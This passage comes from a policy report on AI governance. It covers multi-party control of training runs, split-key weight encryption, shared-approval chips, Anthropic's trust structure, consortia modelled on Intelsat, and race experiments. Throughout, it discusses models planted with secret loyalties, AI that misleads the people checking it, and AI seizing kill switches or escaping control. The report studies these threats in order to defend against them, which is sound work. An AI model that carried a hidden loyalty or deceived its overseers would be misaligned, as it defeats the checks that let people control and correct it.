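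The whistleblower rules don't cover many of the people most likely to discover a plot. They protect only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only for complaints about a danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. An engineer whose boss ordered a secretly loyal model might meet neither condition. General whistleblower laws may protect the engineer, but only if the order breaks some other rule.

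### Whether any of the laws slows a developer

Under the state laws, a company can let its staff use a model the day after it finishes training it. No state requires minimum tests, a waiting period or permission. From 2027, New York and Illinois will require a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state, but the statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day. By comparison, OpenAI's median researcher used more than $2,000 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026.

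The duty to follow a published framework could slow a company that had promised a month of tests before internal use, because the company would have to run the tests or publish a change to the promise. But the duty also gives a company in a hurry a reason to promise little. Because the quarterly summaries stay confidential, a careful company cannot use them to show its rivals that it has slowed down.

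The EU Code comes closest to requiring restraint. Companies that sign it agree to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. However, each company decides what counts as acceptable, and Kwon and Casper warn that signatories might use weaker safeguards for internal models by arguing that the company is a safer setting.

Stronger penalties could make such promises harder to ignore. Kwon and Casper suggest fines that rise with revenue, personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems, and a ban on releasing models until a company shows that its internal use complies with the law. The ban would put pressure on a developer that depends on sales, but would have little effect on one that plans to keep its best model for internal use.

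## Multi-party control of a training run

Under multi-party control, no single party could start or alter a training run, or alter or use the resulting model, unless others agreed. No US state now requires this kind of permission. The parties might be teams inside one company, a company and its auditor, or several governments.

Multi-party control differs from weaker arrangements in that no party can go ahead with a training run after another has refused. Shareholders own a company together, but its chief executive can usually start a training run without asking them. A developer that consults officials can proceed despite their objections. An auditor who finds a hidden aim in a finished model can report it, but the developer has already trained the model.

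*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, also separates auditing from authorisation. An audit catches a false declaration after the run, while authorisation determines beforehand how the chips may be used. Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors, but only four require an authority to approve training in advance. This approval gives both the developer and the authority a say, unless the authority also runs the developer.

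### The decisions that parties can share

Control of a model depends on who can start the training run, change its data or code, hold the finished weights, and use the model. Sharing control over only the start of the run would leave large gaps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists ways to avoid a rule that covers only large training runs. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, transfer abilities from a bigger one, enlarge a model after its first training, or use more computing power when running the model. An executive could likewise get approval for an ordinary run and then privately fine-tune the resulting model to obey him.

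| Decision | How several parties can share it | State of the method in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a run | A contract that gives another party a veto | Ordinary legal tool |
| | Data-centre software that waits for several approvals | Possible with existing technology |
| | Chips that wait for several approvals | Design only |
| Changing data or code | Separate teams, and review by several people | Ordinary practice in software |
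| | A certified record of every training step | Needs research |
| Holding the weights | Encryption with a split key | Established technique, with gaps while the model runs |
| Using the model | Several people's approval for access | Possible with existing technology |
| | A model that works only with a joint trigger | Research method |

The most ambitious way to share the decision to start a training run is to build the approval requirement into the chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) describes chips that begin work only when every party has signed the workload. Only the holder of a private key can produce a valid digital signature for a given file, and others can check it with the matching public key. If someone altered the workload after the parties had signed it, the signatures would no longer match and the chips would not start.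 Nuclear weapons have comparable locks, called permissive action links, which several authorised people must open together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) adds that such chips would be of little use to smugglers, since they would not work without approval.

Nobody has built a prototype. Ansari rates the idea as speculative, the lowest of four grades of readiness, and lists open questions, including who chooses the signatories, how they manage their keys, and what happens when one of them does not reply. One absent signatory can stop a run if silence counts as refusal, but if it counts as consent, a plotter can get a signatory's approval by keeping them away for long enough.

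Some of the technology needed for approval chips already exists. Nvidia's H100 chip can run software in a protected area that the chip's owner cannot read, and can prove to an outsider which software is running there. But in April 2026 Ansari reported that this protection did not yet cover work spread over several chips, which includes all frontier training, although Nvidia had indicated that a later generation would support it. He cites an estimate that a related technology, on-chip metering of computation, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If approval chips took as long and work had begun that April, they would come into wide use between late 2031 and early 2034, years after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

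Software could provide a weaker form of this control much sooner. Sastry and colleagues point out that a data centre's own software can enforce rules without new chips, and that many cloud companies already run something similar. The software could hold any large computing job until three named people had approved it. Whoever administers the data centre could switch this check off, so it would offer the most protection where the developer rents its chips from another company.

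Parties that share control also need a way to change the rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can enforce a set of rules. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), that processor accepts new rules only with enough valid signatures. A change to the whole system might need a supermajority, while an adjustment within an agreed range might need a smaller majority. An update could also change how the chip accepts later updates. A supermajority that formed only once could therefore give one person control of all future approvals, so changes to the approval rule need the strictest protection.

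A chip can count signatures or calculations, but it can't determine what a model is for. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that norms against malicious use may be hard to turn into rules a chip can check. The people who sign off on a run would still have to work out whether it was part of a plot to seize power.

### Protecting the code, the weights and their use

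A company can divide the work of a training run to stop one person from planting a secret loyalty. Forethought recommends separation of duties, with different teams handling different stages of development, and having several people review all the code involved. A plotter would then have to recruit or deceive someone in each team. Forethought wants separate human teams to keep control of the stages even after AI can do all the work, because otherwise a chief executive could direct the AI agents at every stage alone.

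Reviewers also need to know that the code and data they approved produced the finished model. They cannot check this by training the model again, because a frontier run is too expensive to repeat and randomness in training would produce different weights. The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* therefore calls for a trusted system or third party to record and certify each step. One method that Ansari describes saves copies of the weights at intervals, along with a record of the data used between them. A checker then repeats a few stretches of the training and compares the results. Researchers have not yet shown that this is secure and efficient enough for regulators to rely on.

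A company can take a fingerprint of the finished weights, which is a short string of characters computed from all the numbers in the model. Changing even one number should give a different string. But a fingerprint doesn't prevent tampering, and it can't reveal a loyalty that somebody planted before the company took the fingerprint.

Encryption with a split key gives several people joint control over the weights themselves. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each key-holder knows one other point on the line. Any two key-holders can combine their points to find the line and recover the key, but a single point is consistent with every possible height. With a parabola instead of a line, it takes three people to recover the key. The method is old and reliable, but it protects the weights only while they are encrypted.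 Chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and a person who controls those chips may be able to copy the decrypted weights.

In *Consensus Learning with Multi-Party Perturbation Triggers for Secure Model Access*, Ding and Chen train a model to work only when it receives a trigger that all the parties have constructed together. This restriction is built into the weights, so a thief who copied them would copy it too. Further training can remove other safeguards, though, and might remove this one.

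Contracts between AI companies and governments need no new technology. Forethought thinks they are an especially promising way to share decisions, because they are relatively easy to agree on and could let each side veto particularly dangerous projects or uses. A government cannot rewrite such a contract alone, but either side could break it, and the other might have to go to court after the model was already in use. A government's veto also might not help if its own leader is the one seizing power.

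### Five people with keys

The number of approvals that a rule requires affects good requests as well as bad ones. Suppose that five people hold keys, and that each would approve an illegitimate request with probability 0.2, whether through carelessness, deception or bribery. Each would approve a legitimate request with probability 0.9. These numbers are invented. If the five decide independently and each approves with probability p, the probability that at least k of them approve is

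C(5, k)pᵏ(1 − p)⁵⁻ᵏ + … + C(5, 5)p⁵,

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of five.

| Approvals needed | Illegitimate request passes | Legitimate request passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 6% | 99% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 92% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 59% |

If any one of five key-holders can approve a request, a plotter has five people to try, so more bad requests get through than the 20% a single key-holder would approve. Requiring three approvals blocks most bad requests and hardly any good ones. Requiring all five blocks almost every bad request, but also 41% of the good ones.

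Refusals can also delay legitimate runs. Suppose a developer with a legitimate plan revises it after each refusal and asks again a month later, with the same chance of approval. If all five must approve, the developer meets 0.7 refusals on average and loses about three weeks. If three must approve, the average loss is about six hours. Three weeks of further testing might uncover a dangerous fault if alignment is hard, but if it is easy, the delay mostly postpones the benefits of a safe model, in exchange for cutting the chance of an illegitimate run from 6% with three approvals to 0.03% with five. Someone unsure about alignment might reasonably choose four approvals, which delay the developer by less than three days on average.

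A plotter can also repeat a request that was refused. If the key-holders judged each request on its own, an illegitimate request made every month for a year would have a 51% chance of passing at least once under the three-approval rule, and a 0.4% chance under the five-approval rule. Key-holders should therefore see every earlier refusal and ask what has changed since.

All these figures assume that the five people decide independently. If they all follow one person's advice, they act like a single key-holder, and an illegitimate request passes 20% of the time whether the rule requires one approval or five. If that person is the plotter, the request passes every time.

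Even a small chance of common control cancels most of the benefit of adding signatures. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody controls all five key-holders, and that otherwise they decide independently. The five-approval rule then lets through 10% of illegitimate requests instead of 0.03%, and the three-approval rule lets through 15% instead of 6%. Adding more key-holders from the same place would barely help.

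Key-holders can lose their independence without anyone bribing them. One employer may be able to dismiss them all. They may all rely on a summary that the developer wrote, or ask the developer's own AI to explain the technical plan. If that AI had a secret loyalty, it could mislead them all at once. Dividing the keys between a company and an outside auditor with separate funding, staff and tools would give better protection than dividing them among five of the company's vice-presidents.

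Independent key-holders need information, and some of it would help competitors. Sastry and colleagues say developers would have to carefully limit what they share with key-holders. They warn more generally that leaks of information about computing power could damage trust and intensify races. They suggest research into zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove a statement about a run, such as how much computation it will use, without revealing anything else.

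### How a veto changes the race

Sharing control could reduce race pressure both through the delay it causes and by giving states that fall behind some say over AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers a state that is militarily strong but falling behind in AI, whose leaders may feel pressed to use their military advantage before they lose it. If chips everywhere would accept new rules only with that state's signature, its leaders would keep some say over the technology even if another country built the best models. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, this would lower enmity, because losing the race would be less harmful. States that can make their own advanced chips could still leave the arrangement by producing chips without the signature requirement, but they would do so gradually, so others would have time to respond.

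Sastry and colleagues recognise that multi-party control could stop one reckless developer from acting alone, but could also give every veto-holder enormous power over technical progress. They note that well-meant vetoes in other fields have blocked progress towards the goals they were supposed to serve. A key-holder might demand early access to the model in return for a signature, or a rival company with a key might refuse to sign just to give itself time to catch up.

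The danger of a veto depends on what it covers. Nobody can seize a country just by refusing to let someone train a model. A veto over deployed models is more threatening, because a hostile key-holder could switch off systems that an army or a hospital relies on. Ansari expects many states to reject any arrangement that gives one party such a switch. He mentions proposals to require several independent jurisdictions to agree before disabling chips, but nobody has designed one in detail. Sastry and colleagues add that attackers or misaligned AI might take over the switch. It would be safer to start with approvals for new training runs and for access to models without safeguards.

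### Shared control of the atomic bomb

Forethought suggests that countries could share decisions about AI through something like the Quebec Agreement, under which the United States and Britain pooled their work on the atomic bomb. The UK Parliament's *Quebec* lists the agreement as signed and in force on 19 August 1943. According to Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement*, the two countries agreed never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or give third parties information about it without each other's consent.

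On paper, the two parties therefore shared decisions on use and disclosure, but the United States had most of the means to act alone. According to the preamble, building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste resources, so the United States had borne a far greater expense. Britain's research became part of the Manhattan Project, and many British and Canadian scientists moved to the United States, according to Fandom's *Quebec Agreement*. A joint committee with American, British and Canadian members gave the smaller partners a voice in managing the work. But if a US president had ordered an attack over British objections, the prime minister could only have protested. The agreement falls short of multi-party control because it was a promise to seek consent, which one party was physically able to break.

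The agreement may have reduced rivalry between the two governments, but its purpose was to speed up the work. They wrote that pooling their scientists and resources would finish the bomb sooner, and both feared that Germany might complete one first. AI developers that shared control and also pooled their chips and staff might likewise produce a dangerous model earlier than any of them could alone.

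Another drawback of the clause on information is that it let each government stop the other from telling third parties about the project. If two AI developers adopted the same rule, either could stop the other from warning the public about a model they had built together. A modern version would need to exempt reports to legislators, regulators and auditors from the veto.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

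Anthropic divides power within a single company. According to its October 2026 IPO filing, its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic describes the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI, and says the trustees own no part of the company. In most other shareholder votes, including the election of the remaining directors, the seven co-founders cast 50.1% of the votes through one special share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four founders can decide how to use that share, because each has one vote.

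The founders also own ordinary shares. The Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that these will give each founder about 1.6% of the total vote after the sale. Counting the special share, the seven could cast about 61% of the vote if they all agreed.

These arrangements do not give anyone a veto over a training run. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust acts by choosing directors and cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. To stop a run, the trustees would have to learn about it and then persuade the directors to act or replace them. Anthropic restricted internal use of Claude Mythos Preview for only 24 hours, so staff could be using a model widely long before that process ended.

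The structure does make it harder for one founder to control the company. Suppose the seven had to vote on an illegitimate request from one of them, and each of the others would approve it with probability 0.2. That founder would need three of the other six votes and would have a 10% chance of getting them. If one colleague always sided with the founder, two of the remaining five votes would be enough, and the chance would rise to 26%. The real founders are unlikely to decide independently. They left OpenAI together, two are siblings, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* describes them as close-knit.

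The trust is a more independent check, since its members have no shares to protect. But its power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules, which exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. The board's safety and risk committee has two members, neither of them a founder. Anthropic would come much closer to multi-party control if it barred its managers from starting a large training run without the safety and risk committee's approval, and made that rule hard to repeal.

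The structure may do more to relieve pressure from investors than from rivals. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh its public mission against profit, and it warns investors that this could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. Ordinary shareholders cannot outvote the founders to prevent that. But the founders could still hurry because they feared what a competitor would do with a lead.

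OpenAI's experience in November 2023 is a reason to doubt that the power to replace a company's leaders is enough. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned five days later after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and staff, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Investors had valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion. Anthropic expects to be worth $1.5 trillion, so its trustees could face much greater pressure if they tried to remove its leaders. Key-holders who refused to approve a training run might face the same pressure, but the run could not start until enough of them gave in.

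## One joint project or several rivals

Key-holders who refuse to approve a training run cannot stop a rival company from starting its own. Merging the developers into one project would remove the rival and much of the reason to hurry. But it would give the people running the project more power than the head of any AI company has today.

### Why more developers may mean less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first but makes a disaster more likely, because less is left for safety.

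Suppose the industry has a fixed number of chips. A sole developer that moves some of its chips from safety to speed only gets AGI sooner. One of five developers that does the same also becomes more likely to beat the others, so it has more reason to make the move. Splitting the same chips among more companies therefore shifts more of them to speed. AGI arrives sooner, and the conditional risk (the chance of disaster once somebody builds AGI) goes up. Adding teams also raises the risk in the older model by Armstrong and his co-authors.

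With enough companies in the market, the risk becomes so high that even the winner should expect to lose by building AGI. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors call this threshold the critical market size. Companies race even when their number exceeds it. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that they do so because a disaster would hurt a company whether or not it had taken part, so it might as well try to win.

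In an invented example, safe AGI is worth 100 units to the winner and nothing to anyone else, while every company loses 300 in a disaster. If the risk of disaster is 30%, the winner can expect 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20. A company that drops out can expect −90, because a rival will build AGI anyway. If it stays in as one of three equal competitors, it can expect −67, so it stays. With these payoffs, winning stops being worthwhile at a risk of 25%, and the critical market size is the number of companies at which competition pushes the risk that high. That number might be very large if alignment is easy, but only a few if it is hard.

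The critical size also determines whether giving companies more chips makes them safer. More resources always bring AGI sooner. Below the critical size, they also reduce the conditional risk, because companies spend some of them on safety, but above it they increase that risk. Restricting chips could therefore backfire when there are few developers. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A government could also start its own cautious project, which would encourage private developers to slow down.

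Companies might get much of this benefit without merging. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they get through this period in 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a common rule limits each developer's research to the level that is best for all three together, they take 69 months and the risk falls to about 4%. Under this rule, the three companies remain separate and can still check one another. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the results are an illustration of a mechanism, not a forecast.

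Developers in Gan's model would slow down just as much if they all published their capability findings immediately, because nobody could get ahead. Gan acknowledges that real companies publish late, keep some research private, and cannot stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish.

Competition can also make companies too slow to release products. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two companies that can either release a possibly unsafe product now or test it first. When the danger is fairly low, both may release too early to win customers. When the danger is higher, each may wait for the other to go first and reveal whether the technology is safe. When it is higher still, neither releases, and a merger would not change that. But the model assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe product and prevent further harm, which may be impossible with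 AI that has escaped its developer's control.

The model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* leaves out what the winner does with its power. If a single careful developer builds aligned AGI, this counts as a success in the model, even if the developer's chief executive then uses the AGI to take over the government. A public project has a similar problem, because it would give a head of state his own frontier AI. That would be less dangerous than a full merger, since private developers would still have comparable models.

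### What rivals prevent

Forethought advises governments not to centralise AI development unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. Developers of similar ability can monitor one another's systems. If an army buys from several of them, a secret loyalty planted by one company affects only some of its weapons, whereas a secret loyalty or software flaw from a single project could be in all of them. The project could not rely on its own audits, because the AI systems doing them might be loyal to the same person.

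Competition also gives companies a reason to sell their best models, since customers can otherwise go elsewhere. A single project could keep its best model to itself without losing business. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) adds that a president, who has limited time, could work much more closely with one project than with several. The government and the project would then be less independent and less able to restrain each other.

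The case for merging is also serious. A single project would calm the race at home and could probably afford better protection against theft. It could also set one standard for when to stop, without the risk that a less careful American company would carry on. But regulation might calm a race between several companies, and competition can improve safety when companies look for faults in one another's models or publish safety research to appear responsible. Forethought found it very unclear whether merging would be good or bad, but its best guess was that merging would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

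Whether merging rival projects into one reduces the total risk depends partly on how hard alignment is. Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that the risk of a power grab is 10% if alignment is easy, the risk of loss of control is 30% if it is hard, and merging doubles the first risk and halves the second. Merging then reduces the total risk only if the probability that alignment is easy is below 60%. If safeguards kept the risk of a power grab after merging to at most 15%, merging would reduce the total risk at any probability below 75%.

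One supporter of a joint project has become more hesitant about the idea, in line with this calculation. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* attributes the change partly to ordinary commercial incentives now seeming more likely to solve alignment.

### Safeguards for a single project

If governments merge the developers anyway, Forethought wants them to centralise as little as possible. It prefers a public-private partnership to nationalisation, and suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a US government project designed mainly to guard against loss of control. Under this design, Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts the legal power to block the training or internal use of a model.

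The table combines the main safeguards from both, with their likely effects.

| Safeguard | Effect on a power grab | Effect on haste |
|---|---|---|
| Several companies sell access to the models | Makes exclusive access harder | Little, and sellers may press for faster releases |
| Legislators, courts and allied governments oversee the project | Lets people outside the executive object | Lets them question a rushed decision |
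| Rules against using AI for a person's or party's political gain | Make misuse plainly illegitimate | None |
| Limits on the project's lobbying, advertising and media investments | Make political influence harder to buy | None |
| No senior official can decide too much alone | Forces a plotter to recruit others | May slow decisions |
| The board approves training, internal use and new permissions by supermajority | Reveals new models and uses to more people | Can stop an unsafe model |
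| Any technical employee can halt a training run | Lets an engineer interrupt suspicious work | Allows a very fast stop |
| Staff can dissent through a representative who hides their identity | Protects someone who reports a plot | Protects someone who reports a danger |

Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the concentration of power outside the scope of her proposal. The board would judge whether a model was technically safe, while others decided how to use it strategically. It might therefore have no grounds to refuse if a president wanted to use a well-aligned model to help him defeat the opposition.

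She suggests appointing the board the same way as the one that oversees safety at US nuclear weapons plants. The president chooses up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. If a supermajority meant four votes out of five, no party could approve a model alone, whereas three allies of the president would be enough for a simple majority.

A saboteur could also use the employee's power to halt a run. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore require approval from more senior people the longer a pause lasted, and give the board the final decision on whether to resume.

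Forethought doubts that rules like these would survive once a project became extremely powerful and had no competitor to punish it for dropping them. The strongest safeguards are probably those that give other people working models, because the project's leaders cannot easily take the models back.

### A consortium like Intelsat or CERN

Several governments could jointly own a project, so that members don't have to race each other and no single country controls the result. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases such a design on Intelsat, the treaty organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

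According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries set up Intelsat under an interim agreement in 1964. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that it would keep a majority. For 14 kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of other members with at least 12.5% of the votes. For some of these, the requirement fell after 60 days to 8.5%, the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them. Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969, and a permanent agreement in 1973 capped the US vote share at 40%.

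The version for AGI would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that kept the project's rules, and other investors could buy the remaining 23%.

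Votes would be proportional to shares, so the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as which developer to choose, what rules the AI must follow and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The nine founders together would have 67% of the votes, barely enough to pass a major decision without anyone else's support.

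But companies could buy shares without getting votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, and the treaty counted only the shares that carry votes, the United States would have at least 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is just over two-thirds. Only the need for the other founders' consent would then restrain it, and the draft treaty in *An international project to develop AGI* omits that requirement. Better drafting could fix this mistake, which could otherwise let one government decide whom the AI obeys. The draft also does not list starting a training run as a major decision, although members would have to agree on a general safety policy by a two-thirds vote.

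Countries that did not join could still buy restricted access to the models and receive a share of the profits, provided they trained no frontier models without permission. Members would promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. Countries that refused these terms would lose all AI-related trade.

Half the project's computing power would be in the United States. To stop the US government from taking over, every founder would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Decrypting the model's weights would also need the consent of six of the nine founders, though this would protect the weights less while the model was running. According to the proposal, the United States might reject the kill switches. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those.

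The draft treaty has no procedure for leaving. A small country that left and trained its own frontier model would lose trade and access to the project's AI. But the United States could leave with half the computing power and perhaps the company doing the work, so the other founders would have to rely on the kill switches. The draft requires members to negotiate permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Renegotiation worked for Intelsat partly because everyone expected the US lead in satellites to shrink. Forethought recognises that a country whose lead in AI was growing would have little reason to give up votes.

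CERN, the European physics laboratory, shares power more equally among its members, with one vote for each state. Members can leave by giving notice, and the laboratory publishes its results. An AGI project could not safely publish its weights, and the United States would probably not accept having the same vote as a much smaller country. Forethought also considers CERN a poor match because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce rather than science.

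A laboratory like CERN could instead do only safety research while separate companies built the models. This would concentrate much less power, but it might not stop the race. Fudenberg and Koh find that two companies may keep racing even when safety research advances almost as fast as they can develop AI.

Another design would centralise only the most dangerous work. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) suggests restricting AI that can do AI research, while encouraging companies to develop other abilities, such as forecasting. Companies would keep most of their business, which might reduce their resistance to the plan and their reason to race. Forethought is unsure whether developers can build these other abilities without also building the ability to do AI research. The project would have exclusive access to automated AI research unless independent auditors could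 also use its research models.

### Where the race goes

A merger could leave some racing inside the project. Teams might compete to have their model chosen, and if the project hired several companies, each might cut its tests short to win the next contract. This racing should be easier to control than a race between independent companies, because the project's leaders could order every team to stop.

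The race with other countries is harder to control. Intelsat ended competition among its members, but the United States created it partly to beat the Soviet Union quickly in the space race. An Intelsat for AGI would also start by speeding up, with training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times as large as they would otherwise be. Forethought accepts the earlier arrival of AGI because a large lead would let the project slow down or pause at the most dangerous stage.

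China might not allow that lead to grow. Forethought's 2024 analysis suggests that China could merge its own developers, try harder to steal the weights or blockade Taiwan, which makes most advanced AI chips. If the US government had justified merging American developers by the need to beat China, it might also find pausing politically difficult, however far ahead it was.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between the United States and China in which both sides keep going, however large the catastrophe they risk, when they see the harm from coming second as practically unlimited. A consortium could reduce that harm by offering outsiders access, profits and a promise to respect their sovereignty. One participant in an online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* relayed the argument that countries inside a joint project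 would have less reason to develop frontier AI on their own.

That is more convincing for Germany or Japan than for China. The proposal invites China to invest, but China would not be a founder, and a group led by its main rival would control the weights and the kill switches. China would have to trust promises that it could not enforce. If it raced harder in response, merging the Western developers might reduce the risk of loss of control by a fifth instead of a half. In the earlier example, where merging also doubles the risk of a power grab, merging would then reduce the total risk only if the probability of the easy case was below about 0.38.

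## Rules that bind one developer and rules that bind all

A merger of Western developers would leave China free to race, and any rule that covers only some developers likewise leaves the others free to race. If a law slows one company by making it test its models for a month, its rivals might use the month to overtake it, or they might feel less pressure and test more carefully themselves. There is little direct evidence of how people respond when a competitor holds back.

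### A race between pairs of players

In July 2026 Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han reported an online experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Each participant played a company racing against one rival. In every round both players chose Safe or Unsafe development, then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more per round than Safe, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, and tied players shared them.

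The winner could then lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In a 60% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of leaving with nothing.

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Safe more often with a maximum of 90% than with one of 60%. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, which they measured with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. Both predictions failed. They added the 10% group later, and people in it chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the others did. (One figure caption gives the opposite direction, but the test statistics are clear.)

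They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 people and found that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival chose Unsafe as after a rival chose Safe. For example, a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a rival chose Safe would have about a 70% chance after a rival chose Unsafe.

Players who had fallen behind also seemed more likely to choose Unsafe, but this result is fragile. It was significant in one of the two fullest versions of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113), and the effect reversed when the player's own last choice had been Unsafe. In the type of analysis planned in advance, which lets each pair have its own general level of Unsafe play, neither the rival's last choice nor falling behind quite reached significance (p was about 0.06 for both).

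The scoring helps explain why the size of the danger mattered so little. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. A player who chooses Unsafe once against an always-Safe rival wins by half a step, with only a 10% chance of a setback, and can expect 99 points.

A rule that forced one player to choose Safe every time would therefore let the other win with a single Unsafe choice. Such a rule might make the race less dangerous, but it could raise the risk of a power grab if the unrestrained player is the more likely of the two to abuse a victory.

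The experiment did not test a rule that binds only one developer, because both players always had the same options. But it suggests people in a restrained company who see a rival cutting its tests may want to drop any precautions the rule does not require. A rule that binds both sides from the start could be more stable. If two players each copy the other's last move, they will both keep playing Safe if they both start with it, but if one starts with Unsafe, they will alternate, with one of them playing Unsafe each round.

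A short game between strangers is weak evidence about how companies behave. A setback in the game hurt only the player who had it, whereas an AI model that escapes can harm everyone. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone who was sure to lose could collect the extra 1.4 points per round without risk. This alone could lead people who had fallen behind to choose Unsafe, even if they had no fear of losing.

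### When a laggard gambles

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe examine when a state that has fallen behind will use a technology it does not yet understand. Their model has three levels of knowledge, and the technology is perfectly safe at the highest level. Below that, a state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker version it understands better. In one example, the most powerful version has an 11% chance of causing a disaster that harms both states, and the weaker version has a 1% chance.

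A state at the lowest level has only one version to use, so it must accept the 11% risk to compete. Once it catches up with a leader at the second level, it can get the same performance at a 1% risk. If the trailing state is willing to gamble, the race is therefore safer when both states are at the same level.

Under the conditions that Stafford, Trager and Dafoe analyse, the laggard gambles on a crude version of the technology when its hostility multiplied by the chance that the technology works is high enough. A laggard half as hostile would gamble only if the technology were twice as likely to work. If the product is too low, the laggard waits, and the danger rises when it catches up.

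US export controls on AI chips hold back China but not American companies. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, considers the controls very successful and wants the United States to stay ahead. Under the model, this policy makes sense if the controls leave China too far behind to gamble on a reckless deployment. If they leave China frustrated but still capable, and relations are bitter, they could make such a deployment more likely.

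Making a technology safer can also lead states to take more risk with it. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always use their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17% per attempt. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can hold back. Above 20%, states can settle on the weaker version even when they are level. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make an eventual disaster more likely, because both states would stop holding back. Further improvements would reduce the danger again.

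An audit could have the same effect. If it made a model somewhat safer, the developer might start using the model sooner or give it more freedom. A limit on how all developers may use such models would prevent this, if it stayed in place when the audit went well.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could share some of its discoveries with a laggard that agrees to stay out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up research that might lead to a decisive AI breakthrough. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the pact, they go back to racing.

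Paying a lagging developer not to race can fail where sharing knowledge with it would work. If the leader offers only money, its lead keeps growing until the laggard can no longer catch up, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to credibly threaten to resume racing.

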